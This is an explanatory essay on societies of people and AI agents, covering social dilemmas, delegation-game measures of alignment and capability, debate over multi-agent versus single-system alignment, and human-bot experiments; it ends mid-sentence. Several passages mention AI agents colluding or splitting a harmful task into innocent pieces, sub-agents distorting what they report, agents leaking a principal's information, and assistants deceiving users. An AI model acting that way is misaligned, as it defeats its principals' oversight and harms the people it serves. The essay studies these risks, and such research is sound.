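# Societies of humans and AI agents: how they are modelled, how they fail and what alignment means for them

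## Mixed systems of people and AI agents

A mixed system is a set of people and AI agents whose actions affect one another. An agent is anything usefully described as choosing actions to achieve goals, such as a person, a company, a government or a piece of software that books flights. An agent doesn't need to have a mind. Most AI agents act on behalf of somebody else, called the agent's principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for individuals, groups and other bodies.

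Suppose a few hundred people in one city ask their AI assistants to book a restaurant table for Friday evening. No assistant deals with the other users, but every booking changes what is left for them, and the restaurants respond by asking for deposits or overbooking. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a shopping example in which an agent haggles with several online sellers. If its user cares most about price, the agent might offer to pay in advance for a discount. The seller could be a person or another program.

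Financial markets are an older case. A program's sell order moves a price, a human trader sees the movement and reacts, and other programs react to both. Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents already traded assets worth millions of dollars, though such groups were still fairly rare. The trading also affects people who take no part in it, such as the members of a pension fund.

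In either case, one can ask whether each AI agent does what its principal wants and, separately, whether the overall outcome is good for the people involved. The first question concerns individual alignment, which is how closely one agent's preferences match those of its principal. The second depends partly on collective alignment, which is how closely the preferences of several players match one another. Both kinds of alignment come in degrees, and formal measures exist for each. Even if every agent does what its principal wants, the outcome can still be bad for the people involved, as a very small model shows.

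### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In mathematics, a game is a description of a situation in which several players make choices and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A strategy is a player's plan of action. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values the result.

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both want to eat out on Friday but have not decided where. Each user's assistant can either book one table or hold tables at several restaurants and cancel the extras at the last minute. Holding several keeps the user's options open but leaves fewer tables for everyone else. The payoff table below uses invented numbers, with Ana's payoff first in each cell and Ben's second.

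| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant holds several |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant books one table | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana's assistant holds several | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben's assistant books one table, Ana gets 4 if hers holds several and 3 if it books one. If Ben's assistant holds several, Ana gets 2 if hers does the same and 1 if it books one. Ana therefore does better when her assistant holds several, whatever Ben's does. The same is true for Ben, so both assistants hold several and Ana and Ben get 2 each.

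That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write $u_i$ for the payoff of player $i$, $s_i$ for that player's strategy and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of all the others. Then $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \geq u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$.

Social welfare is a single measure of how well all parties do, here their average payoff. It is 3 if both assistants book one table, 2.5 if only one does, and 2 at the equilibrium, so the game's only stable outcome has the lowest welfare. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The average doesn't show how payoffs are divided. Ana prefers the bottom right cell, where welfare is 2, to the top right cell, where it is 2.5 but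 Ben gets nearly all of the payoff.

An equilibrium also predicts behaviour poorly when some players are human. In negotiation experiments that Gal and Grosz describe, people's willingness to accept an offer varied with traits such as altruism and selfishness, and computer agents that accounted for those traits did better than agents that played the textbook equilibrium strategy.

Few games are pure conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests agree, from pure common interest, through a broad middle range of mixed motives, to pure conflict. There are 144 distinct games with two players, two strategies each and payoffs that only rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by cooperating, if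 only against the third. AI research nonetheless became known for chess, go and poker. By Dafoe and colleagues' count, roughly 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. Two-player games of pure conflict are easier to handle mathematically, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Games with some common interest often lack that guarantee. For example, driving on the left is an equilibrium strategy where everyone does it, but it leads to a crash if an oncoming driver keeps to the right.

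### Why loyal agents are not enough

The payoffs in the table are Ana's and Ben's own, so the example assumes that each assistant is perfectly aligned with its user, yet the evening still goes badly. A more obedient assistant would not help, and a more capable one might only reach the bad outcome faster. A cancellation fee, or a promise that each assistant could hold the other to, would help by changing the game without changing whose interests each assistant serves.

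Hammond and colleagues make the more general point that aligning AI agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people want different things. They expect well-aligned agents to show the same mixture of cooperation and competition as human society.

Even without diverging interests, errors that are tolerable in one system can compound when many systems react to one another. A trading program that sells a little too readily when prices fall may cost its owner almost nothing, but if a hundred such programs trade in one market, each sale can set off the next. Testing one program on its own would probably not reveal this problem.

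Then there are things that a group can do although no member intends them. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may combine or collude in ways that produce capabilities or goals which nobody could ascribe to any one of them. One can imagine a harmful task cut into pieces, each innocent by itself, with a different agent working on every piece. Asking whether each agent obeyed its instructions would turn up nothing wrong. (The same authors sort the ways in which such systems fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.)

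There is also a decent case that capable AI agents could make cooperation easier. They could search through more possible compromises than people can, monitor agreements, or act as mediators, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. Ana's assistant could propose to Ben's that both book one table. But if neither can check or enforce the deal, either can still get the payoff of 4 by breaking it. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a car in heavy traffic is trying to cross several lanes, and the driver beside it will make room only if the car commits to moving on and not staying in the gap. So the optimistic case requires agents that are not only loyal and intelligent but also able to give other parties reason to believe their promises.

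### How the research developed

According to Dafoe and colleagues, computer scientists in the 1970s and 1980s mostly simulated groups of artificial agents, using tools from game theory and the study of complex systems. In the 1990s and early 2000s they turned to building systems for inherently distributed tasks, such as auctions, disaster response and the management of shared resources. Kraus argued in 1997 for more attention to cases where the agents' interests partly conflict.

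AI researchers traditionally described an agent as repeating a cycle in which it acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. They treated other agents, including people, as part of the environment. Gal and Grosz explain that for what they call mixed-agent groups, designers also had to represent the other parties' beliefs and plans, and to model how people really decide and communicate. The early theories assumed a team with a shared goal. That works for several doctors and a computer system looking after one patient, but an autonomous car and the pedestrians around it are heading to different places. Outside the laboratory, people also follow several plans at once, make mistakes and do things for no clear reason.

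Results from groups made only of AI agents may not hold in groups that include people. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, even when those drivers only inched forward at a junction.

Much of the subject's present vocabulary comes from two works published in 2020. One of them, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), classifies delegation by the number of people who delegate a task and the number of AI systems that carry it out. The number of people comes first in each label. One person with one system is single/single delegation, one person with several systems is single/multi, and several people sharing one system is multi/single. The general case, several people with several systems, is multi/multi. An institution can count as a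 single person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger observed that most technical research on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with single/single delegation.

Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would stay for long in the single/single case, where one party delegates to one AI system, a view they called the multiplicity thesis. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators also have a financial reason to sell copies, and rival groups have reasons to reproduce what they have seen. The thesis implies that solving the single/single problem will bring on the problems of multiple parties and systems, which makes it risky to leave those until later.

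Critch and Krueger set out two answers to whether that calls for technical work in advance. An optimist can expect people to coordinate by ordinary political means, as they did with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in stock prices that Critch and Krueger trace to the trading algorithms of competing parties. They decline to predict which will prove right, and recommend preparing for multi/multi delegation in technical detail before anyone needs the solutions. How quickly the harm develops seems to me the main thing to ask about any new case, because governments had years to negotiate over ozone damage but would not have that time in a market crash.

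That same year, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a field called cooperative AI, which would research how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. They describe most alignment research as "vertical" because the human principal has priority over the machine. They focus on "horizontal" problems, where several principals all count and the hard parts are bargaining, trust and commitment. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given, so it treats a perfectly aligned assistant and its user as having purely common interests, which is only one extreme among the possible games. Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish the perspective of an individual trying to do well among others from that of a planner who wants the whole population to do well. They warn that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude or coerce outsiders.

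A research group called Alignment of Complex Systems started at Charles University in Prague in 2022, with Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak at its core. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kulveit in *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), introduced his work as a mathematical study of complex systems made up of humans and AIs. Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists machine learning, the theory of complex networks and ecology among the fields the group draws on. Kulveit and Gavenčiak later worked with several contributors to the cooperative AI paper on the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published. That report deliberately leaves out the alignment of a single system and criticises developers for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems will soon interact.

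### Alignment interfaces and the dispute over what comes first

The Prague group starts from the alignment interface, a boundary between two parties whose goals may differ. Examples are the boundaries between a user and an assistant, an AI developer and its model, and a company and a state. Researchers usually pick one interface and set the others aside, which is reasonable if the problems at different interfaces are largely unrelated. A common plan of this type is to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and trust it to then sort out politics.

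The group thinks it quite likely that the problems interact strongly. One example is a narrow AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people. Even if its developers aligned it well with its owner, it could upset politics within and between countries. Proposals for AI that does not lie are another example, since a standard of truthfulness affects users, companies and governments at once. These examples are plausible, but they do not measure how strong the interaction is.

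The group also looks for interfaces within what most alignment proposals treat as a single party. A company is an agent made up of other agents, and even one person wants incompatible things. If Ana wants both to save money and to eat somewhere expensive, "aligned with Ana" has more than one meaning. The group worries that an AI built to serve her might pressure her to be more consistent because that would be useful to the AI.

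Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI risk for decades, objected in the comments under the group's announcement that the interface between developers and one powerful AI is vastly harder and more lethal than any other, and different in kind. If a lab employee sold the code to a foreign power, he argued, that would be a terrible security problem, but preventing it takes entirely different skills from building a very intelligent system that does not kill everyone. He thought nobody had a plan for the technical problem. He suspected that people were drifting towards questions about governments and cooperation because those looked more solvable, and then drawing diagrams that made the two sorts of problem look alike. He allowed that better governance might leave the world readier to use a technical breakthrough if one came.

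A defender of the programme replied that this picture depends on sharp thresholds between systems too weak to help and systems strong enough to kill. The defender argued that if capabilities grow more or less continuously, politics and daily life will change a great deal before the most dangerous point. No single system would gain a decisive advantage, because even the strongest would be weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would resist a takeover. Safety would then depend on the whole population of AI systems and people, including their ability to coordinate against any system that tried to dominate. The defender also asked what happens if AI systems inside the labs do much of the alignment research while governments and the public fight over its direction, since the political interface would then directly affect the technical one. The defender conceded that someone who believed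 in sharp thresholds should be much more pessimistic, including about the group's work.

One commenter shared Yudkowsky's reaction but didn't see continuity as the main point of disagreement. Another complained that the reply combined three assumptions: that models which behave very differently lie far apart in the space of possible models, that progress will be slow, and that people can build AI weak enough to be safe yet strong enough to help with alignment. One can believe any of these without the others. The claim that nobody gains a decisive advantage depends mainly on slow progress, and it would be false if a lab pulled far ahead in a few months, even if that lab's progress were continuous.

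If Yudkowsky's argument is right, it establishes which problem is the most lethal. It doesn't solve Ana and Ben's problem, since their assistants already do exactly what they are told. The reply doesn't make the single-AI problem easy either, and an assistant that deceives its own user would wreck any agreement that relied on it. Which problem should come first in practice depends a good deal on how much time passes between the first powerful and reliable agent and its many copies. With a decade in between, institutions could perhaps adapt as they did over the ozone layer. If the copies follow within weeks, the rules that govern them have to exist beforehand.

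## People acting through AI agents

Ana's and Ben's assistants valued exactly what their users valued, so a single payoff table could describe all four. A real assistant may pursue something slightly different from what its user wants, or may be bad at getting it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models both possibilities.

In a delegation game, each person, or principal, has exactly one AI agent and leaves every decision to it, so only the agents act. The model consists of two games over the same actions. The agent game gives the agents' payoffs for each outcome, meaning only the payoffs that their behaviour tends to maximise. The principal game gives the principals' payoffs for the same outcomes. The aim is to measure the principals' welfare loss, which is how far their average payoff falls below the best average they could have had.

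People who act through AI agents can lose out because an agent doesn't act as the person it acts for would like, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of control, or because the agents don't work well together, a problem of cooperation. Either problem can come from differing preferences (alignment) or a lack of skill (capability), which gives four things to measure.

### Two cars and two roads

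Two self-driving cars, each with a passenger, can take the autobahn (A) or a beachfront road (B). A car gets a payoff of 6 for A or 2 for B. If both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 on A or 2 on B because of congestion. The cars' payoffs come from Sourbut and colleagues. The passengers' payoffs are illustrative. The first passenger prefers the beachfront, and the second has the same payoffs as the second car.

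| Roads (first car, second car) | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs (illustrative) | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 3 | 1.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 6, 6 | 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

A car does better on the autobahn whether the other car takes it (3 rather than 2) or not (6 rather than 0). Both therefore take it, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and their average welfare is 3. If only one took it, the average would be 4, the highest they can reach. Their ideal welfare is 6, but that would require each car to have the autobahn to itself.

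The passengers average only 1.5 at this equilibrium, though both would get 6 if the first car took the beachfront and the second took the autobahn. Better cooperation between the cars wouldn't reliably fix this, because the cars average 4 whichever of them takes the autobahn, and the passengers average only 2 if the first car takes it.

### Measuring alignment

Payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0 express the same preferences as 30, 60, 20 and 0, so one can't simply subtract one player's payoffs from another's. Sourbut and colleagues first put them on a common scale. In their experiments they subtract the mean of a player's payoffs and divide by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Write $\hat{u}^i_\nu$ for the rescaled payoffs of principal $i$ and $u^i_\nu$ for those of the agent. Individual alignment is then

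$$\mathrm{IA}^i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{u}^i_\nu - u^i_\nu \rVert$$

It is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have exactly opposite ones.

Over the outcomes AA, AB, BA and BB, the first car's payoffs are 3, 6, 2, 0 and its passenger's are 0, 2, 6, 3. Both sets have a mean of 2.75. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75, −2.75 for the car and −2.75, −0.75, 3.25, 0.25 for the passenger, each with a norm of about 4.33. Dividing both by this norm gives a distance between them of about 1.63, so individual alignment is 1 − 1.63/2, or about 0.18.

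The score is easy to misread. With this normalisation, it depends only on the correlation between the two sets of payoffs, and an agent whose preferences are unrelated to its principal's scores about 0.29. The first car's preferences are therefore slightly opposed to its passenger's. A score of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98. The score also changes with the normalisation. The paper's own worked example uses the largest deviation instead of the Euclidean norm, and the same car and passenger would score 0.33 under it.

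Collective alignment extends the idea to a group. One imagines an extra player whose only goal is the group's average welfare, and measures how far each real player's preferences are from that player's:

$$\mathrm{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m^i}{\sum_j m^j}\,\lVert \mu^w - u^i_\nu \rVert$$

Here $\mu^w$ stands for the imaginary player's payoffs and $m^i$ for the norm of player $i$'s payoffs before division (4.33 for each car), so players with more at stake count for more. The two cars have a collective alignment of about 0.35, compared with 0.51 for the two passengers, who want different roads.

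### Measuring capability

An agent's individual capability is how well it responds to what the others do, on a scale from its worst available response (0) to its best (1). A car that takes the autobahn nine times out of ten scores 0.9. The score doesn't depend on whose goals the car pursues, so a car can score 1 while driving its passenger down the wrong road.

Collective capability measures how much a group improves on the result of selfish play. It is inspired by the price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999 to compare the best possible welfare with the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. The price of anarchy is usually a ratio, which is 4/3 for the cars, but Sourbut and colleagues use the difference, which is 1. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) attributes the price of anarchy to a mismatch between individual and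 social objectives. This mismatch can't be the only cause, because players with identical goals can also end up in a poor equilibrium. For example, two friends may both go to the worse of two cafés because each expects to find the other there.

Agents with collective capability CC achieve welfare of at least

$$w_\epsilon + \mathrm{CC}\,(w_\star - w_0)$$

where $w_\star$ is the best reachable welfare, $w_0$ is the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest welfare at which agents with their level of individual capability might settle. For fully capable cars $w_\epsilon$ and $w_0$ are both 3. A score of 0 means that they might always end up in the same traffic jam, and a score of 1 that they always split up.

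The score is the same whether the cars manage this through a promise, a traffic signal or a habit. Training may also help. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes small language models that learned to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as Ana and Ben's. In these games, which had no human players, the models came close to the cooperative payoff against copies of themselves and still defected against an opponent that always defected.

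Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. Whatever values any three of them take, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1, so a good score on one is no evidence of a good score on another.

### A limit on the principals' losses

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the welfare that the principals lose:

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w}(\sigma) \;\leq\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}^i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}^i) \;+\; r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\big] \;+\; R(\sigma)$$

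Hats mark the principals' quantities, and $\sigma$ is what the $n$ agents do. The left side is the gap between the principals' best average payoff and the one they get. The parts on the right are as follows.

- The sum over $\hat{m}^i(1-\mathrm{IA}^i)$ is the possible cost of misaligned agents. It is larger for principals with more at stake, since $\hat{m}^i$ is the norm of the principal's payoffs. $K$ is a constant that depends on the choice of norm and is 1 for the Euclidean one.
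- $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is what the agents can lose through their own individual mistakes.
- $(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)$ is the part of the price of anarchy that the agents fail to overcome.
- $r^*$ converts the agents' welfare into the principals'. Each pair has a ratio $r^i = \hat{m}^i/m^i$ between the principal's stakes and the agent's, and $r^*$ lies somewhere between the smallest ratio and the largest.
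- $R(\sigma)$ is a remainder for groups in which that ratio differs from pair to pair. With a suitable $r^*$ it vanishes if all the ratios are equal or if the agents are perfectly aligned with one another.

For the two cars and the illustrative passengers, every ratio is 1 and the remainder is 0. The first car's misalignment adds about 7.07 and the failure to split up adds 1, so the passengers lose at most 8.07. They actually lose 4.5, which is the most they could lose in this game, so the theorem's bound is correct but uninformative. The bound is more useful for well-aligned agents. If the first passenger had equally strong preferences but an alignment of 0.9, the misalignment part would fall to about 0.87.

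Collective alignment appears mostly in a separate result, which sets an upper limit on the gap between the ideal welfare and the best reachable welfare. For the cars, that limit is about 2.83 and the actual gap is 2.

### How bad it can get

Ana and Ben's evening went badly although both assistants were loyal, and in other games with the same structure the loss can be almost total. In one prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 0.99 each if both cooperate and 0.01 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its victim 0. Perfectly aligned and rational agents both defect, so each principal loses 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the 0.99 towards 1 and lowering the 0.01 towards 0 brings the loss as close to 1 as one likes.

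Agents can also reach a bad outcome when they want nearly the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical lost luggage. The airline pays each of them the lower of the two claims, then adds a small bonus for whoever claimed less and deducts a small penalty from the other. Both would do well by claiming the maximum, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. As the number of possible claims grows, the bonus becomes trivial relative to the sums at stake. Sourbut and colleagues show that the players' collective alignment and the share of welfare they lose then both approach 1, so they measure collective capability separately from alignment.

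Small errors can compound, as with the trading programs, until almost all the available welfare is lost. Suppose two agents would get 1 each if both chose A, which is the only equilibrium, but both choose B and get 0.0095 each. Either could raise its payoff to 0.01 by switching to A alone, and a third option would give it nothing. Each agent is getting 95% of what it could, given what the other does, so each has an individual capability of 0.95. Together, however, they have lost more than 99% of the available welfare. Sourbut and colleagues point out that many games are less fragile than this. If every near-equilibrium lies close to a true equilibrium, small mistakes lose little welfare.

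### Why perfect agents may still disappoint

Even when agents are perfectly rational, cooperative and aligned with their principals, Sourbut and colleagues can guarantee only that the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The result may not give the principals the highest possible average welfare.

The reason is that individual alignment compares preferences and leaves out how much is at stake. The first passenger might now be rushing to a hospital, with ten times the payoffs of the first car (30, 60, 20 and 0), while the second passenger still has the same payoffs as the second car. Both cars are perfectly aligned. If they cooperate fully they will split up, and the cars' average payoff is the same whichever gets the autobahn. The passengers, however, average 31 if the first car gets it and 13 if the second does. Both outcomes are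 Pareto-optimal, but 13 is worse than the 16.5 that the passengers would have averaged if both cars had selfishly taken the autobahn. Cooperation between perfectly aligned agents can therefore make the people they serve worse off on average.

Maximum welfare is guaranteed again if the ratio between the principal's stakes and the agent's is the same for every principal-agent pair. To arrange that, somebody would have to decide how to weigh one person's interests against another's, which can't be done with mathematics alone.

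### Random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested these results on randomly generated games, without people or trained AI systems. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each, and averaged the principals' welfare over all the outcomes that agents of the given capability might produce.

Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, apparently because coordination is easy in such small games. Low collective alignment limited welfare even when conditions were otherwise close to ideal. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed anywhere from 0 to 1. The theoretical limit became less precise in larger games and at low values. In another 100,000 simulated games, unequal ratios between principals' and agents' stakes could reduce the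 principals' welfare even when the agents were fully aligned and lost nothing by their own standards.

The games were built to match the definitions, so these results confirm the algebra and give a rough idea of sizes, but they don't show how real driving software would score. That would require estimating the measures from behaviour. In the simulations, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. Payoffs from a sample of outcomes are enough to estimate alignment, but estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved and didn't, and observing them act both separately and together.

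### A market run by agents

The assumption that each person has one agent and never acts directly is strong, but one experiment came close to meeting it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees told its Claude model in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

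Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. Across items that sold at least twice in the four runs, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People barely noticed the difference, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one.

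The seller loses whatever the buyer saves through a better price, so the average amount of money stays the same. A welfare measure that averages payoffs, as in the theorem, could therefore leave out most of this advantage. In the model, a more capable agent is good for the group or at least harmless in the worst case, but in the study much of its benefit to one person came at another's expense. Anthropic calls the study a pilot. The participants were volunteers from its own staff, and the sums were small.

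### Several agents, or a chain of them

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user, Alice, who talks to several AI systems from competing providers and then chooses an action herself. None of the systems needs to share her goals. For example, an airline's system may favour flying and a railway's may favour trains. If a weighted average of the providers' preferences matches Alice's, and if a perfectly aligned system could have led her to the best choice, then she learns that choice in every Nash equilibrium between the providers. She does as well as she would with one perfectly aligned adviser, even though each of her advisers would score below 1 on individual alignment. The result depends on the mixture of preferences, so ten advisers with the same bias wouldn't help her.

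*ALIGN* (2026) analyses a principal who asks several language-model agents for one answer each and then chooses among them. At equilibrium, the principal can do at least as well this way as with a single agent that supplies the same number of candidate answers. The proof assumes that the agents' interests don't conflict with the principal's, because otherwise they might submit answers that undermine the task.

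An agent may also delegate work to sub-agents that its user never sees. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that these sub-agents see different parts of a task and don't automatically share their intermediate work. That is harmless if they report truthfully and have the same goals, but a sub-agent with other goals could distort what it passes on. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) represents these chains by recording both the party that gave an agent its task and the person the whole chain is meant to benefit. It measures the agent's shortfall against that person's welfare. This seems right, because an agent can fully satisfy the agent above it and still fail the user.

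### People who choose when to delegate

Most people don't hand over every decision. They look at the task, decide whether to trust the agent with it, and sometimes take over. (Delegating may change their behaviour too: *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which it held people to a plan and others in which it made them more selfish.)

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when delegation is wise if the agent shares the principal's payoffs but the principal is unsure what the agent believes. Delegating is the better choice in every possible decision only under total trust, which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a given amount, she comes to expect that too. Hardly anyone trusts an adviser that much on all subjects, so the paper also considers weaker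 conditions for particular kinds of decision. For example, someone might sensibly let an agent choose the route but not the destination.

In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent reports its confidence before each task, and the user delegates only if the report suggests that success is likely enough. An agent that gains from being chosen may have a reason to misstate its confidence. The delegation game of Sourbut and colleagues doesn't include this incentive because its principals can't refuse to delegate.

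### What people tell their agents

Sourbut and colleagues define their measures as if everyone's payoffs were known. In practice, an agent has to learn them from its user, and what it learns may be incomplete. After an interview of less than ten minutes for Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Users may also have a reason to lie to their own agents. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied people who use learning agents in repeated games such as online auctions. They found that users can generally gain by giving their agents false information, which creates a second game between the users.

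Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, worked out exactly how much there is to gain. Suppose that an advertiser's agent bids whatever value the advertiser reports, that an advertising slot is worth 10 to the advertiser, and that the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest report of 10 leads to a bid of 10 and no profit. A report of 5 wins half the time with a profit of 5, for an average of 2.5. If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, honesty is the best policy. In general, the most a user can gain by lying is the difference between the best action that any report could have led the agent to take and the action it takes after an honest one:

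$$G_i = \max_{m \in \mathrm{Reach}_i} U_i(m) - U_i(\pi_i(\theta_i))$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the user's true situation, $\pi_i(\theta_i)$ is what the agent does when told the truth, $\mathrm{Reach}_i$ is the set of actions that some report would produce, and $U_i$ is the user's expected payoff. Honesty is optimal exactly when telling the truth already produces the best action in $\mathrm{Reach}_i$ for the user. Dube notes that a useless agent can meet this condition, because one that does the same thing whatever it hears gives nobody a reason to lie. For the delegation game, the result means that one can't safely calculate individual alignment from what users say they want, since an advertiser who reports 5 may value the slot at 10.

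An agent that knows its user's payoffs may reveal them to the other side. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acting for someone would leak information that the other side could exploit, or fall for manipulative claims. Both sides in these tests were AI systems. Neither general capability nor standard alignment training guaranteed loyalty, but further training of fairly small models cut leaks in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points.

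Finally, principals might deliberately give their agents goals that differ from their own. Suppose that two cars meet at a narrow gap and crash if both insist on going first. Their owners can't predict what the cars will do, but they could arrange for both cars to stop and wait whenever both would have insisted, and instruct them to treat that wait as if it were as bad as a crash. If the cars then make the same choices as before, the only difference is that a delay replaces the crash. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) calls such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves everyone at least as well off however the original game would have gone.

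The argument relies on the assumption, stated formally in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), that agents play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure. That paper also bases its improvements on commitments that can be verified afterwards, since an owner who secretly left the old instructions in place might gain from the other car's caution. Improvements are also possible without changing the payoffs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the agents are programs that renegotiate whenever their usual strategies would lead to a wasteful result. When the owners do change the payoffs, the cars score below 1 on individual alignment because they treat a delay as a disaster, but this makes their owners better off.

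## Experiments with people and machines in one group

A delegation game takes people's goals as given. In real groups, people copy one another, return favours and often give less to a partner they believe to be a program, so a machine can change what the people around it do. To measure this, researchers put people and machines into the same game and pay the people according to the results. They vary how many machines take part, how the machines behave, who the machines are connected to and whether the players are told about them. They then compare the results with those of all-human groups.

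Machines can change a group's results by acting differently from people, even if nobody notices them. People may also treat a machine differently from a person, and machines react to other machines. The presence of machines can also change how people treat each other. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) calls these first-, second- and third-order differences, respectively. Experimenters can't separate them by comparing average results, so they often mislead participants about who is a machine.

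### Bots in human networks

In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis added simple programs, or bots, to networks of people trying to solve a colouring puzzle. Each player picks a colour and sees only the players next to them, and the group succeeds when no two neighbours have the same colour. Suppose four players in a row have chosen green, purple, purple and green. The two in the middle clash, but if either one switches to green, that player clashes with the neighbour on the other side instead. The row is therefore stuck in a Nash equilibrium. If the player at the left end switches to purple for no reason, the second player clashes on both sides and switches to green, which solves the puzzle.

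A bot that occasionally picks a colour at random makes these apparently pointless moves. In Tsvetkova and colleagues' account of the experiment, groups finished sooner if the bots were slightly random and had many neighbours, especially when the puzzle was hard. Clashes between people also became easier to resolve, even when the players knew that some participants were machines. Bots that imitate people can be less helpful. In a game about forming groups, bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and the mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups.

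The colouring puzzle gives everyone the same goal, but in a public goods game each player gains by keeping money that would do more good in a common pot, and contributions usually fall over time. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports such a game with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised the rate of cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game, more than the other kinds of bot tested. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a bot of this type that openly suggested linking cooperators and excluding people who gave nothing. It succeeded where several hidden bots that only set a good example had failed. The higher average may have come at the expense of the excluded players.

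### When people know that a partner is a machine

People often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. March surveyed more than 90 experiments with computer players and found that people tended to act more selfishly when such players were present, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022).

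It is difficult to separate the effect of a machine's behaviour from the effect of people knowing that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did so in 2019 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some participants played a person and others a bot, and the researchers told them either the truth or a lie about which it was. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), the bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage once participants learned that they were bots. An operator therefore has a reason to hide that its agent is a machine, and can even claim that the people it deceives are better off.

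A newer experiment found no penalty at all. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot in each group for ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round a player received 100 tokens and contributed some number $c_i$ of them to the pot. The researchers' software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so that player $i$ ended the round with

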